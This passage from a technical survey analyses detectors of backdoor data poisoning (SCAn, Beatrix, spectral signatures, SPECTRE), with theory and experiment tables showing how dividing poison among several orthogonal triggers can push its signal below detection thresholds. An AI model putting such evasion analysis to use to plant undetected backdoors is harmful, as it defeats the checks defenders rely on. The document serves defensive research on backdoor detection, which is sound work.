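The same expression gives SCAn's statistic J if d is measured in units of the clean variation, because SCAn is close to 2-means applied after whitening. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) similarly showed that J is a distance between the two groups weighted by the share of poison, so SCAn needs enough poisoned examples to work. Tang and colleagues put the number at about 50 when inputs arrive one at a time.

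Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested both detectors on CIFAR-10 with only 150 poisoned images. They also computed the silhouette score between the true poisoned and clean groups, which shows how far apart these were. The figures are averages of three runs:

| Trigger | Silhouette score of the true groups | Detection rate, activation clustering | Detection rate, SCAn |
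|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.47 | 100% | 99.1% |
| Different for each image, made by a generator network | 0.44 | 30.6% | 62.9% |
| Clean-label | 0.40 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Different for each image, invisible | 0.39 | 0% | 91.8% |
| Source-specific | 0.29 | 33.1% | 100% |
| Second image blended in faintly | 0.26 | 0% | 0% |

Several of the averages are close to one third or two thirds, which is what we would see if a detector found nearly all the poisoned images in some runs and none in others. SPECTRE removed at least 96.4% of the poisoned images in each of the six attacks, so they were detectable every time. Activation clustering's failures therefore come from how it searches and decides, not from a lack of separation between poisoned and clean images.

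### Beatrix

SCAn assumes that the features of clean and poisoned examples follow normal distributions with different means and the same covariance. Ma and colleagues tested the features of a network backdoored with image-specific triggers and found that about 60% did not follow a normal distribution. Their detector, Beatrix, measures how features vary together.

Suppose two features each take the value 1 or 3. In clean examples one is high when the other is low, so the pairs are (1, 3) and (3, 1). In poisoned examples they agree, so the pairs are (1, 1) and (3, 3). Both groups have the mean (2, 2), and neither feature is unusual by itself. But their product is always 3 in clean examples and either 1 or 9 in poisoned ones.

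A Gram matrix collects all such products. In an image network, a layer's output consists of channels, each holding one feature's values at every position in the image. If v is the matrix with one row per channel, the Gram matrix is

G = vvᵀ,

so each entry multiplies two channels position by position and adds up the results. Beatrix also computes higher-order versions,

G^p = (v^p (v^p)ᵀ)^(1/p),

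which raise every value in v to the power p first and so give strong activations more weight. Averaged over many examples, G depends on both the mean and the covariance of the features. That is why it can reveal poison whose mean matches the clean mean.

A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries in each Gram matrix. Ma and colleagues allowed only 30 clean images per class, too few to estimate a covariance matrix for that many entries, so Beatrix treats each entry separately. For each class and entry, it computes the median over the clean images and the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from that median. An entry within ten MADs of the median scores zero, and an entry outside this range scores its relative distance from the range. The example's score is the average over all entries, and the defender sets the threshold so that, for instance, 95% of clean images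 fall below it.

To decide which classes contain poison, Beatrix divides each class by these scores and compares the two parts with a kernel two-sample test, which makes no assumption about the shape of either distribution. Ma and colleagues compared this procedure with their own versions of the two older detectors. The table gives the F1 score for identifying target classes, which combines precision and recall into one number up to 100%:

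| Detector | Traffic signs, fixed trigger | Traffic signs, image-specific | CIFAR-10, fixed trigger | CIFAR-10, image-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 92.5% | 11.1% | 79.1% | 42.1% |
| SCAn | 96.2% | 36.9% | 91.4% | 47.1% |
| Beatrix | 96.8% | 91.1% | 92.7% | 90.9% |

The advantage appears almost entirely with image-specific triggers. When tested on individual CIFAR-10 images, half of which had such triggers, Beatrix caught 99.0% of the triggered images, and 95.4% of the images it flagged were triggered. Eight clean images per class were enough to identify the target class, and the method tolerated up to five poisoned images among the 30. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) later found in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* that Beatrix fails when representations have more than about 9,000 dimensions.

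SCAn and Beatrix both need clean data. Gao, Peng and colleagues objected in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025) that such data is often unavailable. Their alternative, TellTale, tracks each example's loss during training. ASSET and confusion training also rely on the training process.

### Distance and density scores

The simplest way to score an example is by its distance from the average. This fails on raw inputs. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) describes a test that discarded the 5% of training images furthest from the mean image. It removed none of the poisoned images, whereas discarding 5% of the training images at random would have removed about 5% of the poisoned ones.

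In representation space, detectors usually use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in clean standard deviations. With clean mean μ and covariance C, its square is

(h − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(h − μ),

the squared length of the representation h after whitening. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) uses it to screen text inputs. The best layer varies from attack to attack, so the method computes the distance at every layer, puts the results on a common scale and keeps the largest. *DUP* (2025), also for language models, adds up the distances from selected layers and combines them with a spectral score for how representations change between layers.

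Ordinary variation can hide a modest shift, as with the squared length in SPECTRE's tests. If clean data are Gaussian in 100 dimensions, a clean example's squared distance averages 100, with a standard deviation of 14. A shift of five clean standard deviations adds only 25 to the average.

Nearest-neighbour scores don't need a mean or a covariance. The distance from an example to its k-th nearest neighbour, for instance, is large when the example is isolated. But some regions of clean data are naturally sparse, so the local outlier factor divides the density around an example's neighbours by the density around the example itself. A value well above 1 indicates an outlier. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) applies this factor to the clients in federated learning, and defines the density around a point as the inverse of the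 average "reachability distance" to its k nearest neighbours.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, used a simplified version. If d_k(q) is the distance from q to its k-th nearest neighbour, the score is

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ d_k(q)/d_k(o),

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o. They tested it on CLIP, a type of model that learns from images paired with captions. Since captions don't sort images into classes, the detector compares each image with a random batch of 1,024 others. On a ResNet encoder, the AUROC was between 97.1% and 99.96% in ten attacks that poisoned between 0.01% and 0.1% of the data. The plain distance to the k-th neighbour did almost as well. Results were worse on a vision transformer, another type of image network, where the simplified factor fell to 71.5% against a clean-label attack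 that itself succeeded only 19% of the time.

### Predictions for several triggers in one class

Suppose K triggers share one target class and shift representations in different directions, so the poisoned examples form K small groups. Based on their algorithms, the detectors should produce different outcomes in this case, though the experiments with several triggers may contradict these predictions.

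Activation clustering can return only two clusters, but the class now contains K + 1 groups. In a simplified example without dimension reduction, a class has 88 clean examples, half at −1 and half at 1 along one direction, so their standard deviation is 1. It also has 12 poisoned examples, shifted by 4 at right angles to that direction. Isolating the poison reduces the total squared distance by 12 × 88/100 × 4² ≈ 169, while cutting the clean group in half reduces it by only 97. The best split therefore isolates all 12 poisoned examples.

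Now divide the poison among three triggers whose shifts are at right angles to one another. The table gives the reduction from each way of splitting the class, with the largest in bold. (Isolating two of the three groups is never best.)

| Poisoned groups | Length of each shift | Isolate all poison | Isolate one group | Halve the clean group | Poison isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 12 | 4 | **169** | same | 97 | 12 of 12 |
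| Three of 4 | 4 | 56 | 62 | **85** | 0 of 12 |
| Three of 4 | 6 | 127 | **139** | 94 | 4 of 12 |
| Three of 12 | 4 | 136 | **177** | 116 | 12 of 36 |

In the second row, 2-means splits the clean group in half and puts poisoned examples in both clusters. The clusters have 48 and 52 members, so the class passes the size test. With longer shifts, 2-means isolates one poisoned group and leaves the other two with the clean examples. Even longer shifts don't help, because the three groups also move away from one another. If the shifts all pointed the same way, the groups would coincide and 2-means would treat them as one.

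Using the true number of clusters doesn't always isolate the poison. With three poisoned groups of four examples and a shift of 4, the best split into four clusters still halves the clean group and merges one poisoned group with one of the halves. Splitting into five clusters isolates all the poison. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) shows the same effect in a set with three unequal groups, where k-means failed to isolate the small groups with three clusters and isolated them with six. But extra clusters also break up the clean data, so a small cluster is no longer a sign of poison.

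Guo and colleagues' detector avoids both problems. It uses DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions without needing their number in advance. For each cluster, the detector takes the difference between the cluster's mean and the clean mean of the class, and adds it to the representations of clean examples from other classes. If the network then assigns most of these to the suspect class, the detector flags the cluster as poison. Guo and colleagues expect several triggers to form several clusters, all of which the detector would flag. DBSCAN needs 20 examples close together to start a cluster, but the detector also discards outliers, so it should catch even smaller groups if they are well separated from the clean data.

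SCAn's two-group model is wrong for a class with K + 1 groups, so SCAn should fail in the same way as 2-means, but in whitened coordinates. In the deer class, with 5,000 clean examples and 500 poisoned ones, splitting a Gaussian clean group in half adds about 3,200 to J. Separating a single poisoned group of 500 adds more than that once its shift exceeds about 2.6 clean standard deviations. If ten triggers share the 500 examples, each group of 50 needs a shift of about 8. If each trigger instead has its own 500 examples, the required shift stays near 2.6, and SCAn should flag the class but isolate only some of the poison.

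Beatrix compares each example with clean ones, so it does not depend on the poisoned examples resembling one another. The number of triggers should affect detection only indirectly, if dividing the poisoned examples among more triggers makes the network learn each one less strongly. Beatrix's results on image-specific triggers support this, although a single generator network produced all the triggers in each of those attacks.

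The Mahalanobis distance should behave the same way when the mean and covariance come from clean data. If they come from the poisoned class itself, more triggers should make detection easier because each trigger's group is smaller. A group that makes up a fraction f of the class inflates the covariance in the direction of its shift, so the shift can add at most (1 − f)/f to the squared distance. In a class of 5,500 examples, this limit is 10 for a group of 500 and 109 for a group of 50.

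Nearest-neighbour and density scores depend on whether a poisoned group has more than k members. With k = 8 in the small example, a member of the group of 12 has eight poisoned neighbours at distance zero and looks as ordinary as a clean example. A member of a group of four has only three such neighbours, and its eighth nearest neighbour is a clean example 4.1 away. The score therefore finds all the poison in this arrangement, where 2-means finds none. If each of the three triggers has 12 examples, the score misses all 36.

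Huang and colleagues observed part of this effect: as they raised the share of poison in a batch, the distance from poisoned images to their k-th neighbour fell sharply, while the distance for clean images hardly changed. They also tested three triggers with one target, at 0.1% poison in total, and the AUROC on the ResNet encoder was 99.7%, about the same as for single triggers. But a batch at that rate contains only about one poisoned image, so this doesn't test what happens when a large group breaks up into small ones. They report successful detection with up to 10% poison, where a batch would hold about 100 poisoned images, more than the k of 16 in their illustration. Group size may therefore matter less in practice than the small example suggests.

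## What the theory guarantees, and what more triggers do to it

Tran and colleagues support spectral signatures with a lemma about a class that contains one poisoned group. The lemma guarantees that the top direction of variance separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones if the distance between the two groups' mean representations exceeds a given threshold.

### One poisoned group

Suppose a fraction ε of the examples in a class are poisoned, with ε below one half, and let v be the direction along which the whole class varies most. Tran and colleagues call the clean and poisoned examples ε-spectrally separable if, for some cut-off t, less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie further than t from the class mean along v, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples lie closer than t.

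Their Lemma 3.1 gives a sufficient condition. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and the shift has length s with

s² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then the groups are ε-spectrally separable. At ε = 0.1 the shift must be about 7.7σ, and at ε = 0.01 about 24σ. Here σ is the standard deviation in the widest direction, so a single direction of large ordinary variation raises the requirement for every trigger.

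The proof starts from the covariance of the mixed class. If D is the clean group, W the poisoned group and Δ the shift, then

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term means that the variance along the shift is at least ε(1 − ε)s². The top direction v must have at least this much variance, but the first two terms can supply no more than σ² of it. The rest has to come from the overlap between v and the shift, so

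(v·Δ)² ≥ s² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)).

Under the lemma's condition, the right-hand side is at least two thirds of s², which is at least 4σ²/ε. The two group means are therefore at least 2σ/√ε apart along v. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, puts at most a fraction ε of each group further than σ/√ε from its own mean. A cut-off midway between the two means therefore separates the groups, except for at most a fraction ε of each.

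The published proof leaves out a factor of 1 − 2ε. The detector measures distance from the class mean and ignores the sign, which multiplies the usable gap between the groups by this factor. With the factor included, the argument still works with the constant 6 up to ε of about 0.05. At ε = 0.1 the constant has to be about 7.4, which means a shift of 8.6σ, and the required constant grows without limit as ε approaches one half. Tran and colleagues call their constants somewhat arbitrary, and the correction matters little when poison is rare.

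Separability, as defined, does not guarantee the removal of all the poison, although they also say it essentially does. In the deer class, with 500 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, the definition allows up to 454 clean images beyond the cut-off and up to 45 poisoned ones short of it. If those 454 clean images had the highest scores, removing the 750 top-scoring images would catch only 296 of the 500 poisoned ones.

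In practice, the detector did much better than the lemma guarantees, removing almost all the poison even though the shifts were smaller than the lemma requires. For the clean birds, σ was 1,194/√5,000, or about 17, so the estimated shift of 68 for the marked planes was only about 4σ, compared with the required 8.1σ. For the cars labelled as cats, the shift was about 5.6σ. Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution, and real representations are evidently easier to separate than that. At this poison share, a shift of 4σ adds 1.3σ² of variance, enough to make the variance along the shift larger than in any perpendicular direction.

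The lemma applies to whole distributions. For finite samples, Tran and colleagues prove a version that requires s² ≥ 10σ²/ε, which means a shift of at least 10σ when ε = 0.1. It also requires on the order of d·log(n)/ε examples, where d is the dimension and n is the number of examples. For the deer class, with 5,500 examples in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 390,000 examples times an unspecified constant.

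### The theorem behind SPECTRE

SPECTRE whitens the class first, so that ordinary variation no longer sets the standard that a shift has to meet. Its guarantee concerns the estimate of the clean covariance, and Hayase and colleagues take it from Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*. Suppose the clean data follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with mean zero and covariance C, and an adversary replaces a fraction ε of the sample with arbitrary points. Given at least about d²/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, an efficient algorithm returns an estimate Ĉ that satisfies

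‖I − C^(−1/2) Ĉ C^(−1/2)‖_F = O(ε log(1/ε))

with probability at least 9/10. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and it would be zero for a perfect estimate. The error doesn't grow with the dimension, although the number of examples needed does.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) shows that one round of the algorithm can turn an estimate with error δ into one with error of order √(εδ) + ε log(1/ε). Repeating these rounds brings the error down to the level in the theorem.

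CIFAR-10 has far too few images for this guarantee. With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, d²/ε² is about 1.7 billion examples, but each class has only 5,000. Reducing the dimension helps, but 20 dimensions still require 40,000 examples, and 100 dimensions require a million. Even ignoring the hidden constants and logarithms, 5,000 examples are enough for only about seven dimensions. SPECTRE makes the problem slightly worse by using differences between pairs of examples, because a difference is clean only if both examples are. When 9.1% of the examples are poisoned, about 17% of the differences are corrupted. The theorem therefore doesn't explain SPECTRE's high detection rates, which are an experimental finding.

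A better algorithm could not close the gap in the full space. According to *Robust Gaussian Covariance Estimation in Nearly-Matrix Multiplication Time* (2020), the best achievable error in this norm is of order ε + d/√n. With 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 examples, the second term is 58, while an all-zero estimate would have an error of 64.

Fewer examples are needed under a weaker measure of accuracy, the largest error in the variance along any one direction. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) notes that, without corruption, on the order of d/ε² examples are enough for an error of ε. That is still about 410,000 here. Hayase and colleagues add that the known robust method that needs a number of examples proportional to d takes exponential time, and that a lower bound makes a polynomial-time method with fewer than about d^1.99 examples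 unlikely.

The theorem puts no restriction on where the corrupted points lie, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the number of triggers. Splitting a fixed amount of poison among ten triggers leaves the guaranteed accuracy unchanged, while adding more poison with each trigger raises ε and lowers that accuracy. But an accurate estimate of the clean covariance is only the input to the detector's last stage, and the number of triggers does affect how much variance the poison then adds and in which directions.

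### Dividing the poison among K triggers

The effect can be calculated from the same mixture model, though this calculation is not a published result. Suppose K triggers share a target class, and each appears in a fraction ε/K of the class's examples. Assume that each trigger's shift has length s, that any two shifts have cosine ρ (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles), and that examples within each group vary as clean ones do.

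The class mean moves by ε times the average shift, Δ̄. The triggers therefore add

(ε/K) Σ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ − ε² Δ̄Δ̄ᵀ

to the covariance. By symmetry, one of the directions that matter is the common direction, along Δ̄. The average shift has squared length s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K], and the variance added along it is

ε(1 − ε)s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

There are K − 1 other directions, which contrast the triggers with one another. Each gains

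εs²(1 − ρ)/K.

If the shifts are orthogonal, all the added variances fade as 1/K. If they are identical, the common direction gains ε(1 − ε)s² however many triggers there are, and nothing fades. In between, the shared part of the shifts sets a floor of ε(1 − ε)ρs². The table gives the largest added variance, in units of σ², for ε = 0.1 and s = 10σ:

| Triggers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
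|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| Limit | 0 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9.0 |

The closest published analogue is the synthetic data of Dong and colleagues, who placed outliers along k orthogonal directions in 128 dimensions. They made the outliers' distance from the clean mean proportional to √(k/ε), so that each direction would still add a variance of about 1. These longer shifts cancel the 1/K drop in variance, but a backdoor attacker who splits a fixed amount of poison has no reason to lengthen the shifts.

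Their work also shows why a guarantee from robust statistics can hold while the poison stays in the data. Robust mean estimation only has to find the clean mean to within about √ε standard deviations, and its filter can stop once no direction has much excess variance. In the example above, one trigger moves the class mean by 1σ, but ten orthogonal triggers move it by only 0.32σ, which is √ε. Up to constants, an estimator could keep every poisoned example and still meet this error bound, but a network trained on the same data could learn all ten backdoors.

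The picture changes if each trigger brings its own share p of the class. Then ε = Kp, and the common direction gains

p(1 − Kp)s²[1 + (K − 1)ρ],

or about ps²[1 + (K − 1)ρ] while Kp is small. Each contrast gains ps²(1 − ρ). Orthogonal triggers no longer weaken one another, and triggers that share a direction reinforce one another.

Ten triggers with 500 images each make up half the deer class, or 5% per trigger. With s = 10σ, orthogonal triggers then add 5σ² of variance per direction, compared with 8.3σ² for a single trigger. At ρ = 0.5 the common direction gains 13.8σ², but this doesn't help the squared spectral score detect poisoned images when they make up half the class.

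### Where the lemma falls silent

Lemma 3.1 might seem to cover several triggers, since it allows the poisoned group to have any shape. But its bound σ² applies to that group too, and the spread between triggers counts towards the group's variance. For K orthogonal shifts, the mean of all the poison lies at a squared distance of s²/K from the clean mean, and the poison varies by at least s²/K along each contrast. The lemma therefore needs

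s²/K ≥ 6σ²/ε and σ² ≥ s²/K

at the same time. Together these imply ε ≥ 6, which is impossible for a fraction. The contradiction appears with just two triggers, and longer shifts don't remove it.

Treating one trigger as the poison and the others as part of the clean group doesn't work either. The poison share is then ε/K, so the squared shift must be at least 6Kσ²/ε. But each of the other triggers adds about εs²/K to the variance of the supposedly clean group, so the condition becomes roughly s² ≥ 6s², which no nonzero shift can satisfy. The lemma requires one shift to dominate, so it doesn't apply to equal orthogonal shifts.

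The conditions can hold together if the triggers share a strong enough direction. At ε = 0.1, they require Kρ/(1 − ρ) to be at least 59, where K is the number of triggers and ρ is the cosine between them. This means a cosine of at least 0.97 for two triggers and 0.86 for ten.

Detection may still work in cases the lemma doesn't cover. Suppose a class has two orthogonal triggers with s = 10σ and ε = 0.1, and its clean data have variance σ² in every direction. The variance is then greatest along the difference between the two triggers, and in that direction the two poisoned groups lie about 7σ from the clean mean, on opposite sides. Spectral signatures square the projection, which removes the sign, so they should find nearly all the poisoned examples.

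With three triggers, a single direction can miss poisoned examples even when the poison determines that direction. The two contrasts between the triggers have the same variance, so the top direction is a random mixture of them. If that mixture is the difference between two of the triggers, examples with the third have a projection of zero and look clean.

A score that uses several directions avoids this. Suppose SPECTRE has whitened a class perfectly in 100 dimensions, and ten orthogonal triggers each shift the representation by ten standard deviations of the clean data. The quantum entropy score with α = 4 weights the ten trigger directions nearly equally and each of the other 90 about 1.8% as much. A poisoned example then scores about 9.6 on average and a clean one about 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 for Gaussian data. On these assumptions, having ten triggers barely weakens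 the score. But SPECTRE must first find the right 100 dimensions, and whether it does depends on noise.

### The random-matrix threshold

These variances describe the underlying distribution, but a detector has only a sample. In high dimensions, the sample variance is large in some directions by chance, which hides a weak signal. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, showed that for complex Gaussian data the signal is lost below a sharp threshold, now named after them. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, extended the result to real-valued data that need not be Gaussian.

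In their model, the data have variance σ² in every direction except a few. As d and n grow with a fixed ratio, an exceptional direction with variance σ² + θ produces a separate large eigenvalue in the sample only if

θ > σ²√(d/n).

Below the threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue is σ²(1 + √(d/n))², the same as with no signal. Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Optimal Detection of Sparse Principal Components in High Dimension*, point out that this level is already hard to exceed when d is comparable to n.

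The limits describe finite samples well. In one of Baik and Silverstein's simulations, with 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 Gaussian examples, the theory predicted top eigenvalues of 4.67 and 3.75, and the simulation gave 4.59 and 3.78. The match was even closer for data that took only the values −1 and 1.

For a class of 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, with a tenth of them poisoned and s = 10σ, the threshold is √(4,096/5,000)σ² ≈ 0.905σ². With K orthogonal triggers, each contrast between triggers gains 10σ²/K in variance, which stays above the threshold up to K = 11. The common direction gains 9σ²/K and falls below the threshold at K = 10. Noise alone produces a top sample variance of 3.6σ².

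The top direction becomes unreliable before the threshold. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, give the squared cosine between a sample direction and the true one. With c = d/n and θ in units of σ², it tends to

(1 − c/θ²)/(1 + c/θ)

above the threshold and to zero below it. When several directions are tied, the formula measures the overlap with the whole set of them. For the orthogonal triggers of the example, it gives:

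| Triggers | Largest added variance | Squared overlap of the top sample direction with the signal | Average squared projection of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0σ² | 0.91 | 91σ² |
| 2 | 5.0σ² | 0.83 | 42σ² |
| 5 | 2.0σ² | 0.56 | 11σ² |
| 8 | 1.25σ² | 0.29 | 3.6σ² |
| 10 | 1.0σ² | 0.10 | 1.0σ² |
| 12 | 0.83σ² | 0 | 0 |

At eight triggers, the average squared projection of a shift is no larger than the variance that noise alone produces along the top direction. The poison therefore disappears completely from the top of the spectrum at eleven triggers, and a detector that relies on one direction would become unreliable several triggers earlier.

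The threshold also rises if the number of signal directions isn't negligible compared with the dimension. Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, found that the increase is proportional to the cube root of the number of directions divided by the dimension. A cube root grows quickly from zero, so even a few directions matter. For about ten directions in 4,096 dimensions, their leading-order formula raises the threshold from 0.905σ² to about 1.2σ², which would lower the limit from eleven triggers to eight.

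Uneven clean data lower the limit much further. Suppose one clean direction, at right angles to the shifts, has variance 5σ² and the rest have σ². With two orthogonal triggers, the contrast between them has a total variance of 6σ², which is still the largest. With three, that figure falls to 4.3σ², so the clean direction is now the top one and a detector that checks only the top direction fails. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi note that isolated eigenvalues of the clean data appear alongside those of the signal, so a detector that examined the next few directions could still find the poison. Perfect whitening would restore the limit of about eleven triggers.

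Splitting the poison across many triggers fails if the shifts they cause share even a modest component. The common direction stays above the noise threshold for any number of triggers if ε(1 − ε)ρs² exceeds 0.905σ², which here means a cosine above 0.10. For the common direction to stay above the clean direction, which has variance 5σ², the cosine must be at least 0.44. The similarity of the shifts therefore matters more than the number of triggers.

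The threshold limits methods that rely on the leading sample directions, including SPECTRE's first stage, which keeps only the top k. Other tests can do better when the signal has more structure. For example, Berthet and Rigollet show that if a shift affects only m of the d coordinates, a search over sets of m coordinates can detect an added variance of order √(m·log(d/m)/n). That can be far below √(d/n), but the search is computationally intractable in general, and the efficient alternatives they propose need a stronger signal.

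### How real representations depart from the model

Recent theory has not removed the main simplifications. Seddik and Seddik model the poison as one Gaussian cluster with one shift and the same covariance as the clean data. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) allows a general covariance, but it analyses how an attack affects regularised linear models, not how a defender finds the poison. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) proves a different kind of guarantee, based on conformal prediction and a trusted clean set, and leaves distance-based tests in representation space to future work.

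Real representations violate the assumptions behind the lemma, the covariance theorem and the K-trigger calculation in several ways:

- The threshold of 0.905σ² assumes equal clean variance in every direction, which the image classes that defeated plain spectral signatures did not have. Language models show uneven variance too. Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *EigenTrack*, found that activations during factual answers depart further from the pure-noise spectrum than those during hallucinated ones. For a detector that whitens well, uneven variance may even help, because the noise is also lower in the narrow directions.

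- The covariance theorem assumes Gaussian clean data, without the heavy tails of real representations. The lemma needs only finite variances, so heavy tails don't invalidate it.

- Both the lemma and the calculation limit how much poisoned examples vary around their own mean. The 500 one-pixel images in SPECTRE's tests varied widely even after whitening, which is why squared length found them more easily than the top direction did.

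- The calculation gives every trigger the same number of examples, the same length of shift and the same cosine with every other. Real triggers differ, for instance in how fast a network learns them. The strongest trigger may then set the top direction and draw attention away from the rest.

- The threshold formulas assume noise that is independent of the signal. Representations come from a network trained on the same examples that the detector inspects, so they are not independent draws. Adding a trigger can also change the representations of clean images.

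- The fixed-total calculation keeps s constant as K grows, although a trigger with fewer examples is often learned less well and probably gets a shorter shift. If s² fell in proportion to the number of examples per trigger, the added variance would fade as 1/K² and drop below the noise threshold at four orthogonal triggers instead of twelve.

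## Experiments that divide the same poison among more triggers

If triggers shift representations in unrelated directions, and a fixed amount of poison is divided among K of them, each should add about 1/K as much variance as a single trigger would with all the poison. The main experimental test of this prediction is still the one Hayase and colleagues published with SPECTRE in 2021. They trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with poisoned images of trucks labelled as deer. They divided these images among one, two or three trigger pixels, each with its own position and colour. In another set of attacks, they used one or two wave patterns instead.

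Each detector had the usual removal budget, set from the exact number of poisoned images. Activation clustering also had an oracle that always picked the cluster with the larger share of poison. The detector then drew images at random from that cluster, repeating the clustering before each draw, until it had used up the budget. This avoids the method's unreliable decision rules but limits the detection rate, because if half of the chosen cluster is clean, about half of the removed images will be clean too.

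### One, two and three pixels

The table gives the number of poisoned images that each detector removed and the number that random removal would catch on average. The last two columns give the attack success rate without any defence, first for test images with one trigger pixel and then for test images with all the trigger pixels.

| Poisoned images | Pixels | Chance | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Success, one pixel | Success, all pixels |
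|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 68 | 471 | 375 | 500 | 94% | 94% |
| 500 | 2 | 68 | 172 | 186 | 495 | 83% | 99% |
| 500 | 3 | 68 | 147 | 204 | 486 | 74% | 99% |
| 250 | 1 | 18 | 103 | 54 | 249 | 89% | 89% |
| 250 | 2 | 18 | 9 | 35 | 237 | 59% | 89% |
| 250 | 3 | 18 | 0 | 35 | 241 | 50% | 91% |
| 125 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 122 | 63% | 63% |
| 125 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 118 | 6% | 11% |
| 125 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 122 | 23% | 62% |

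With 500 poisoned images, the spectral detector's detection rate fell from 94% with one trigger pixel to 34% with two and 29% with three. In networks retrained on the remaining images, the combined pixels still triggered the backdoor more than 90% of the time. SPECTRE's detection rate fell only from 100% to 97%, and retraining after its filtering eliminated the backdoor.

Most of the spectral detector's loss came when the second pixel was added. In the worked example of the noise threshold, sampling noise alone did not hide the poison until there were about eleven triggers, so noise is an unlikely cause. Ordinary variation among deer photographs is a more likely cause, and SPECTRE's ablation supports this. On the three-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images, the version without whitening removed 153 of them, hardly more than the plain detector, even though this version scores images along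 several directions. Whitening with the ordinary covariance raised the number to 336, and whitening with the robust estimate raised it to 490. With 250 poisoned images, the three versions removed 0, 119 and 245, and with 125 they removed 0, 37 and 123.

(The main results give 486 for the attack on which the ablation gives 490. Small disagreements like this recur in the paper. The largest concerns two pixels and 250 images, where SPECTRE misses 13 images in one table and 30 in another.)

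Hayase and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison. With 62 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed 59, 59 and 57 of them in the attacks with one, two and three pixels, respectively. With 31 it removed 30, 25 and 0, and with 15 it removed none in any of the three attacks.

The results for 62 images are odd because SPECTRE found nearly all the poison even though the network had barely learned the divided triggers. Two pixels together succeeded on 1.7% of test images, and three on 1.0%. SPECTRE was probably detecting something other than the pixels, most likely the trucks, which appear in every group of poisoned images however many pixels are used. In the mixture calculation, the shifts would then share a component that does not shrink as the number of triggers grows.

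### Nine other pairs of classes

Trucks labelled as deer turn out to be an easy case for SPECTRE. In an appendix, Hayase and colleagues repeat the one-pixel and three-pixel attacks on nine other pairs of classes, with 500 and 125 poisoned images. They don't report averages, but their table gives the following:

| Average over nine pairs | 500 images, one pixel | 500 images, three pixels | 125 images, one pixel | 125 images, three pixels |
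|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance baseline | 13.6% | 13.6% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Spectral signatures | 76.0% | 7.0% | 10.9% | 0.6% |
| Activation clustering | 54.0% | 22.2% | 10.3% | 3.4% |
| SPECTRE | 99.6% | 84.6% | 98.3% | 47.7% |

With 500 images and three pixels, the spectral detector did worse than random removal. It found 17 or fewer poisoned images in seven of the nine pairs, where chance would give 68. SPECTRE's average also hides a wide spread, especially with 125 images. The table shows how many images each detector removed with three pixels:

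| Poisoned images show | Labelled as | Spectral signatures, of 500 | SPECTRE, of 500 | SPECTRE, of 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Horse | 15 | 498 | 122 |
| Ships | Frog | 3 | 428 | 119 |
| Cats | Ship | 1 | 482 | 113 |
| Horses | Airplane | 14 | 489 | 108 |
| Deer | Car | 0 | 461 | 0 |
| Airplanes | Truck | 15 | 374 | 47 |
| Birds | Dog | 17 | 375 | 27 |
| Dogs | Cat | 159 | 400 | 1 |
| Frogs | Bird | 93 | 300 | 0 |

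In the first five rows, the attack labels an animal as a vehicle or a vehicle as an animal. In the other four, both classes are animals or both are vehicles. With 500 images, SPECTRE found an average of 94% for the first five pairs and 72% for the others. With 125 images, the averages were 74% and 15%, although SPECTRE found none of the deer labelled as cars. With one pixel, the kind of pair hardly mattered, and SPECTRE always found at least 94%.

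This pattern fits the idea that SPECTRE was partly detecting the source class. A truck among deer stands out whatever pixel it carries, but a dog among cats stands out less, so the detector has to rely more on the triggers. However, Hayase and colleagues did not make this comparison. It comes from looking for a pattern in nine pairs after the fact, and the pattern doesn't appear in the spectral detector's results.

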